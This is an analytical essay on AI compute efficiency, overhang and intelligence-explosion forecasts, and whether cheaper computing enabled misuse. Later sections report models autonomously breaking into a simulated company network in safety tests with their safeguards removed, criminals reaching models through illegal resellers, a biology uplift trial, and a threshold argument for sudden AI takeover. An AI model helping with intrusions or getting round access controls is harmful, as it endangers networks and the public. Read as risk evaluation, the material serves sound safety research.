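Mixture-of-experts models still need memory for all their parameters, but that memory can be slow and therefore cheap. At 4 bits, the parameters that DeepSeek's model uses for each token take up about 18.5 GB, so a computer whose memory delivers 100 GB a second could generate about five tokens a second. If the model used every parameter for each token, it would need more than three seconds per token. A mixture-of-experts model generally performs worse than an equally well-trained ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, though the gap depends on the design.

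### Enough hardware for a harmful campaign

Small models of a given size have also become more capable. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests, including mathematics, science questions and following instructions. Among models that averaged above 35%, the 25th-percentile size fell about tenfold in a year.

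That rate may not apply to the most capable models. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%, and developers may have trained some models to do well on these particular tests, as Puri acknowledges. The measure also depends on what people submit, so the typical size falls without any new advance if many people upload slightly altered copies of one good small model.

Puri then estimated how much hardware a criminal would need for disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and fake images. Puri started from real cases, such as a disinformation campaign about Brexit, and divided them into tasks like writing a post or generating a picture. Puri measured the calculation and memory traffic for each task on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, and ran a simulation many times with different model sizes, text lengths and image sizes. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

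For every type of campaign, one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra could cover much of the estimated range. Ten V100s would exceed even the upper estimate for every type, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. This is plausible for text. Writing a million 50-token posts with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a chip that sustains 30 trillion operations a second would finish in six and a half hours.

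The comparison covers the chips' speed but not their memory. Puri measured the models at 16 bits. At that precision, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, but a V100 has at most 32 GB. An attacker would need to quantize the largest models in the study or spread them over several chips.

A simulation like this can show that a campaign of a certain size would not be stopped by a lack of hardware, but not that it would work. The fraudster still needs accounts that the platform doesn't delete, victims who believe the messages, and a model good enough to replace the people who wrote the original messages. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough, but expects that they soon will be if they are not already.

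Some experiments support that expectation for single tasks. Puri cites one in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters persuaded people about politics better than a human control group did, and another in which people recognised fake faces from a small image model only about 60% of the time. Neither tested a whole campaign.

### Can a budget of $1,000 catch up?

These examples concern fixed tasks, which become easier to afford as models improve. A company with a growing budget might still stay far ahead in overall ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that its lead will eventually shrink, because each further increase in compute improves a model less. They use an estimated relationship between compute, C, and loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

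L = 1.7 + 1,070 / C^0.155

The 1.7 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Two developers each begin with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods that improve by a factor of 2.8. One keeps spending $1,000 on each model, while the other increases its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Their formula gives these results:

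| Years | Large developer's spending | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the large developer's advantage in compute keeps growing. By the twentieth year, the developer would be spending roughly the world economy's annual output on one model. Nobody could spend that much, but the gap would be even smaller if the developer's spending stopped growing earlier.

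The date of the peak depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older scaling study, the peak comes after about ten years. The model also assumes that new methods help both developers equally, but the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that they help large training runs more, which would slow the small developer down.

A small gap in loss can still matter for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time looks similar on single questions to one that does so 95% of the time, but over 20 steps in a row, the first succeeds 82% of the time and the second 36%. Similarly, when Gundlach and colleagues converted loss into scores on a test of general knowledge, they found that the large developer's advantage lasted longer the more correct answers a task required.

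The most important assumption Gundlach and colleagues make is that both developers are trying to predict the same fixed body of human text. Models can gain skills that this text doesn't contain through reinforcement learning and training on text written by models, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds in those cases. They also accept that loss may be a poor guide in competitive situations, such as a contest between an attacker's model and a defender's, where being slightly better may be enough to win.

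In this calculation, people who only run models catch up faster. With a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens, a user can run a model that is in effect nine times larger each year. The gap disappears once the user can afford the best model. But this assumes that somebody makes the best model available, which its owner may refuse to do.

The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best at any price, and found that the gap on a knowledge test had shrunk greatly. When they grouped open models by number of parameters instead, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing. They call these data inconclusive, partly because parameter count is a poor guide to training cost.

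### What still takes a data centre

The largest open models are still too large to run on ordinary computers. Even with its parameters stored at 4 bits each, Kimi K2.6 needs seven 80 GB chips just to hold them. Training a leading model is far harder than running one. One H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would take more than 50,000 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4.

People who can download a capable model don't have to train it, so high training costs keep such models in few hands only until a developer releases a comparable one. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The comparison leaves out models that companies use only internally, and open models may do worse in practice than their scores suggest. The lag could also grow again if the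 companies behind the best open models stopped releasing them, however cheap compute became.

Similar abilities take longer to reach a laptop after a model's release. Kimi K2.6 has 37 times as many parameters as Qwen 3.8 27B. If the size needed for a given level of ability kept falling tenfold a year, a model of Qwen's size would match Kimi K2.6 after about 19 months. Puri measured that rate at much lower scores, so the wait could be much longer, especially for long and unfamiliar tasks on which small models tend to fail.

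## Does inefficiency protect, or does it leave room for sudden gains?

The forecast that a laptop model might match Kimi K2.6 in about 19 months assumes that efficiency improves steadily, but it could also improve suddenly. If a model does useful work while wasting most of its compute, someone might find a better method and get a far more capable model out of the same chips. On this view, inefficiency is a reason for concern because it leaves so much room for improvement.

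A margin of 1,000 lasts 4.6 years under the margin formula for the first section's hobbyist, whose budget stays flat. If another invention cut the necessary compute 26-fold, as the transformer did in one set of experiments, that would fall to 2.4 years. But we can't tell from a model's inefficiency when anyone will learn to reduce it, so forecasts of sudden gains need as much checking as forecasts of safety.

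### A hundredfold within months

Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) described an overhang as a time when people could already build transformative AI but had not done so, because nobody had realised it was possible. Once somebody realised it, the resulting system would be far more capable than everyone expected. Jones worried that the world was in an overhang, and thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

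The argument was mainly financial. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in salaries, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment. Any of them could have spent a billion dollars on a larger model. Compute could also have been cheaper. By Jones's figures, a day of calculation at 10¹⁵ operations a second cost about $1,000 on Nvidia's professional chips, but could in principle cost $25 on its gaming cards.

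Jones thought some other obstacles, such as linking half a million chips and extending GPT-3's short context window, might take longer than months to overcome. Running costs seemed less serious. Jones estimated that a page from a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would cost $2, compared with $60 in the 2021 LessWrong post. The estimate was lower because it started from the cost of electricity and hardware instead of OpenAI's price.

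The supply of chips already made the timetable doubtful. Jones estimated that the chips for GPT-3 amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. A project 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales, and Jones acknowledged that several such projects could exhaust the supply.

Nine months later, nobody had announced a training run close to 100 times the size of GPT-3's. Jones called the post "shrill", regretted not having made more concrete predictions, and now saw a substantial chance of only a tenfold increase within 18 months. Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 17 months and a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years.

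Jones was right about what companies could afford but greatly underestimated how hard it would be to convince the people who controlled the budgets. Gwern had given reasons for this in the replies to Jones's post: Google's researchers were too focused on short-term products, DeepMind expected to rebuild the human brain module by module, and OpenAI's rivals in general lacked "the courage of their convictions".

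Jones also hoped that if a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 still posed no obvious challenge to human supremacy, progress would slow to the pace at which chips improve, and people would be safe with something that was "merely HyperGoogle". Grok 4 used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, and spending has kept rising since. Companies were able to scale up as Jones described, but they took five years to do it.

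### Millions to create, pennies to run

Gwern described a related overhang in 2020. Training a powerful neural network costs millions of times more than running it, so anyone who can afford to train one can also afford to run many copies. Even at OpenAI's retail price of 6 cents a page, the roughly $4.6 million spent on training GPT-3 would buy 77 million pages of text.

The hardware used to train a language model can afterwards run many copies of it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about 2. The hardware that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could therefore process 900 billion tokens with it in the same time. If training took a month, that is about 350,000 tokens a second, or 62,000 copies working at human reading speed. The real number would be lower, because memory limits how fast a model can generate text.

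One reader found the gap reassuring, since a system so expensive to train can't quickly retrain itself. Gwern replied that it wouldn't need to. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, developers could distil a large model into a small one, and experience from training one model makes the next one cheaper. Gwern recalled that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 cost about a fifth as much to train the second time.

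The copies of GPT-3 caused no sudden change because none of them could do a researcher's job. The ratio of training cost to running cost shows how quickly an ability could spread once a model has it, but not when a model will acquire it. Reasoning models have also weakened Gwern's comparison, because answering a hard question can now cost several dollars.

### Would using all the hardware make change gradual?

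Some people who worried about AI took the overhang as a reason for developers to advance AI as fast as possible. They reasoned that if the smartest systems always needed nearly all the world's computing hardware, no single breakthrough could make it possible to run thousands of them at once. Change would then come in small steps, and people would have time to adapt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. Humans evolved from apes gradually, yet too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, a system that occupied much of the world's hardware might be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster systems could soon follow. If training takes up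 the hardware, that hardware becomes free to run copies as soon as training ends, as Gwern also pointed out.

They see plenty of room for AI to become more efficient, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb. That comparison overstates the gap, because a data centre serves many users at once. Their objection about timing rests instead on their view that nobody is close to knowing how to make AI systems care about what their designers want, and that building smarter systems sooner doesn't solve this.

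The premise that one system would use up the world's hardware is also false. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to 20 million H100s. Running at 30% of their peak speed, those chips could have done all the computation for Grok 4's training in about a day. Most of them were busy with other work, but their owners could reassign them. The stock has also grown about 3.3-fold a year, partly because AI companies keep ordering more. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and then rushed to build far more hardware.

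### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Today's main version of the inefficiency argument concerns AI systems that do AI research. If they find better methods, developers can run more of them on the same chips, and the additional systems could find further improvements. In the extreme case, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people. The objection is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

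The strength of this brake depends on how far research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The table shows research output when labour grows 1,000-fold and compute for experiments stays the same, with the two inputs weighted equally and output starting at 1.

| How well labour replaces compute | Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
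|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1 |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 2 |
| Moderately | 1 | 32 |
| Perfectly | Infinite | 500 |

If the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour is 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that existing estimates of this elasticity cover almost the whole range from no substitution to easy substitution.

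### A forecast in which only compute matters

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, chose one end of this range. They assumed that compute for experiments is the only input that limits progress in methods, A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much additional experiments help. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, methods improve half as fast. A model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

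Whitfill and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the methods stay the same and only the compute changes, so a graph of time horizon against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales. The line was roughly straight, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. The line levelled off for the largest models, though less after correcting for how the developers had balanced model size and data. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive.

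They then applied the theory to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability on such tasks is seven years. If more compute helps less as models get larger, as the levelling off might suggest, the delays are longer.

An appendix adds human researchers to the calculation. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI could increase research labour much faster than hiring does. If compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, then by the same equation, labour growth of about 5.5-fold a year would fully offset the halving. That result assumes an elasticity of 1, and with a much lower elasticity, no amount of labour would be enough.

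The forecast also assumes that time horizons grow at a constant rate. They had doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling about every three and a half months for models released since 2024, even though training compute did not start growing twice as fast. A slowdown in compute growth could still delay AI, but the forecast's dates are based on a trend that was already slower than recent progress.

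### A forecast in which only labour matters

Tadepalli made the opposite choice. His model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments. He separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is the amount of research a chip delivers on those tasks.

An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers spread themselves over more tasks. Because ideas become harder to find, each kind of progress also has to outpace the growth in research effort. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios that must both exceed 1:

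efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The 0.92 is the yearly growth in efficiency on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.5, and the 0.86 is the growth in research staff, a factor of 2.4. In the second ratio, 1.93 is the growth in time horizons and 0.46 is the part of that growth that comes from better methods. The 1.31 describes how work is spread over short and long tasks, and it means that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The 0.39 reflects how much the tasks that people still do hold back the rest.

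At these values an explosion only just occurs, since each doubling of research effort makes AI 2.1 times more efficient and the minimum is a factor of 2. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability ratio did in 37%, only the efficiency ratio did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support a probability estimate.

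The outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest improvement, but it occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, efficiency has to grow faster than that for an explosion to occur. Of the estimates of algorithmic progress in the first section, 1.6 and 1.88 are too low, while 3, 10 and MIRI's range of 16 to 60 are high enough. However, most of those estimates are for training, and Tadepalli's model uses the efficiency of inference.

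Some measured progress may also disappear if compute stops growing, because many new methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with three times last year's compute and finds that last year's methods would have needed 3.3 times as much compute as the new run to match it. With only last year's compute, the gain from the new methods would be 2.5 times. Davidson considers the effect small, especially if companies compare their methods every few months.

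A correction of only about 6% would bring Tadepalli's efficiency returns below 1. With Davidson's invented numbers, the correction would lower them by roughly a quarter if it applied in full. It probably doesn't apply in full, because Tadepalli relies mainly on the falling cost of running models and partly on an estimate that already leaves out gains from scale.

The two forecasts can't settle the disagreement, because Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no explosion, and Tadepalli leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments that might prevent one. He acknowledges this omission and calls such compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

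### Has AI already sped up research?

Companies report that AI does a growing share of their research. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 summarises OpenAI's figures in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and the company's programming agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The article also gives METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as their historical trend.

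METR's estimate doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may have made the same change as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Nobody had credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

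Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also places a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but can't isolate its cause because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer reasoning within the same few months. One of the four measures, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

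### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss seems to offer more direct evidence about methods, because it covers models before any reinforcement learning. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts by token, as is customary, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 37%. The first three figures below and the fifth come from Pachocki's post, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The fourth comes from a Taiwanese newspaper, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

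| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is the sevenfold acceleration mentioned in the first section. At the later rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous three years.

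The measurements have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. OpenAI also admits it had little unseen text to test on. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In 2026 the opposite seems to have happened, with a break in the loss but, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), no matching break in two indexes of capability. METR tentatively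 attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

Anthropic has now published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), also stresses that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

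### How much came from better methods?

No one outside OpenAI can tell from the published data how much of the fall came from better methods, because loss depends on effective compute and OpenAI has not published how much actual compute went into each model.

Even the total gain in effective compute is uncertain, because part of the loss comes from text that no model could predict. The exponent of 0.155 from the previous section's formula can illustrate this, though it describes ordinary text and not OpenAI's code. If the unpredictable part of the loss were zero, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take 3 times the effective compute. If it were 0.5, the same reduction would take 19 times the effective compute, and if it were 0.65, about 260 times.

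Suppose the true figure were 19. If OpenAI's training run had grown fivefold, better methods would account for the remaining factor of 3.8, or 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the run had grown 19-fold, better methods would account for none of the gain.

Some evidence suggests that the real share is above zero. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who wrote, without giving a figure, that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. gw cites Greg Brockman's remark that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research. That would make better methods part of the cause, but most of the research would predate the agents of 2026.

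According to gw, the catch-up described in the first section also drew on OpenAI's own overhang. Once the company had solved its training problems, it could use waiting chips and accumulated research together, in several steps over five or six months. This resembles what Jones feared in 2020, but within one company, and the delay came from technical trouble rather than a failure to see what was possible.

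Pachocki wrote that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they recently did in mathematics. Mathematicians can check a proof without training a model, but researchers have to run experiments to test a new training method, so limited compute could slow advances in pretraining more than it slowed those in mathematics. OpenAI could test how much by following Davidson's suggestion to train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute and publish the result.

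## Did harm follow when costs fell?

If pretraining keeps improving, people will get more work out of a model for the same money. That increases the danger only where cost was holding attackers back. Someone who wants to break into a company, make a virus or sway an election also needs access to a good enough model, and may need practical skill, materials or an audience. One way to find the barrier is to ask who, if computing were free, could do something they can't do now.

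### A network that cost $168 to break into

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company network. The institute, a British government body that evaluates AI models, calls the network Zero Energy and considers it the hardest it has built. The institute deliberately left a weak route in its earlier networks for models to find, but not in this one. The models had to find a way in and take over the network without human help.

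Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the times and costs:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

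Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways in which a real attack would have been harder. The institute tested the models without the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

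The test therefore shows little about whether the models could get in from outside or escape notice. They may be weak at escaping notice. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's hacking skills, gives it a 52% success rate on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. The institute describes Zero Energy as hardened too, so the two evaluators evidently use the word differently.

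### Lower price or higher ability?

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time even though its tokens were the cheapest of the three. GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token, according to Falcon Internet's company blog, so an attacker with $429 could have bought more tokens from Sol and might still have failed. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so extra spending might have made up for some of the missing ability.

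Results from an easier network suggest that money can't fully make up for a weaker model. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small and poorly defended network, according to the AI Security Institute. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder reports that human experts would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, and that the models' results were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

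More spending helped these models. But in a later chart that The Decoder reproduces, newer models complete more steps with the same number of tokens, while older ones such as GPT-4o stop making progress early, so someone with only GPT-4o would probably never have finished all the steps, however much they spent.

The cost began to fall quickly only once a model could do the job. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by 61%, from $429 to $168. Most of the saving probably came from a quicker attack, since the input price fell by only a fifth. Both sums are small for a serious criminal. Even $429 is less than four hours' pay for the $120-an-hour engineer in Ord's comparison, so few people who would pay $168 would have refused to pay $429.

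The barrier on this network was therefore model ability. Ability depends on compute because OpenAI had to train the model, but an attacker who uses the finished model doesn't pay for the training. Customers also face OpenAI's safeguards, which the company says it tightened when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. It reserves a more permissive version for approved security professionals, so a criminal can't get that version just by paying for it.

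### What attackers did with cheaper tools

Software fixes increased before attacks did. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still saw no rise in the exploitation of software flaws to match the number vendors were finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

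Epoch AI cites sceptics who had made a similar point about the models themselves. They argued that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that disaster follows as soon as a capable model goes on sale. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because criminals need time to build tools around a model and defenders may be using that time to fix vulnerabilities.

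By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining software written for security testing with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the report from earlier that month, since some attackers may have used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

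These attacks looked nothing like the one on Zero Energy. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses were new, and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs' advantage was that they were fast, thorough and cheap to run in large numbers. They could take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Cheaper searching can make an unprofitable attack profitable. Suppose one company in a thousand has left a key exposed, and a thief who finds it gains $20,000. Checking a company is then worth $20 on average. A skilled person who needs an hour per check and could earn $120 elsewhere won't bother, but a thief using a program that does the check for $1 makes an average profit of $19.

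Cost was therefore part of the barrier to routine attacks, but mainly the cost of skilled labour. Once a program can do the person's work, making computing free would raise the profit in this example only from $19 to $20. Attackers also don't need their own data centre. Russian-speaking criminals used Cursor, a commercial AI coding assistant, to hack seven companies in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which cites a Reuters report based on data from Gambit Security.

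The NCSC did find that defenders have one advantage, because current attack programs make a lot of noise on a network and are easy to detect. It warned that later versions might be stealthier. If they are, the evasion scores in tests like Irregular's will matter more than the price of a run.

### A trial with 153 beginners

In biology, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but received no teaching beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The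 other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only four people with models and five without completed all three, so the difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. Only the last of the three comparisons was statistically significant.

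The trial is stronger evidence against a very large benefit than against a modest one, which it could have missed. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish it.

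Computing costs can't explain why so few succeeded, because participants could use the models as much as they liked during their sessions. The most any participant used was 1.4 million tokens, which would cost at most $70 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

The participants lacked skill. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues think beginners may not know enough to recognise such mistakes or to ask the right follow-up question. Some of the necessary skill is physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because keeping cells free of contamination is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

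Outside the trial, obtaining materials would be a further barrier. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, cells and reagents, and set the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. They warn that their results don't show that a beginner could set up a working laboratory or complete such a project alone, and the trial didn't measure how many would fail to do so.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as a worst case for newer ones. They note that specialised biology systems have since made far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. Fewer mistakes could remove part of the skill barrier, which a lower price alone would not do. OpenAI has relied on access controls rather than price. It can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests that have both peaceful and harmful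 uses when they come from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Cost was therefore not the barrier for these beginners, and there is little reason to expect it to stop experts. An expert might ask a model for help with only a few hard steps, and some useful biological tools, such as AlphaFold, took far less compute to train than a language model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had conceded that cost hardly matters for a catastrophe that someone needs to cause only once.

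### Cheap text and scarce readers

Cheap text should have made the most difference in propaganda. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) argued that a model could write in seconds the long articles that take people time and expertise, and that models were likely to be more cost-effective than human propagandists for some campaigns. It also cites an experiment in which readers found propaganda articles by GPT-3 nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns.

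Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated that only about 25% of a model's output would need to be usable for it to save a propagandist money, and that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%.

Both figures are close to what we would expect if a person can check a post four times as fast as write one. If a fraction p of the model's posts are usable, the checker has to read 1/p of them for every post the campaign keeps. Leaving out the cost of computing,

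cost with the model / cost of writing by hand = 1 / (4p)

The two costs are equal when p is 25%, and using the model saves 71% when p is 85%. Computing costs have little effect on this result, since BLOOM could write 100,000 emails for $32 in 2022 and Puri's simulated campaigns needed only a few old chips. Almost all the remaining cost is wages for the people who check the posts, which cheaper computing doesn't reduce.

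Writing is also only one of a campaign's expenses. If it makes up 30% of the budget, cutting writing costs by 70% reduces the total by 21%. The campaign still has to find people who will read and share the posts. Persuasion experiments avoid this problem because the researchers provide the readers.

Influence operations that use language models have struggled to find readers. In 2024, OpenAI reported on operations that had used its models to write articles, posts and comments about elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. Straight Arrow News reported that none had gone viral. According to OpenAI's October 2026 account of Russian and Iranian operations, their reach varied, but comments written by AI drew little attention.

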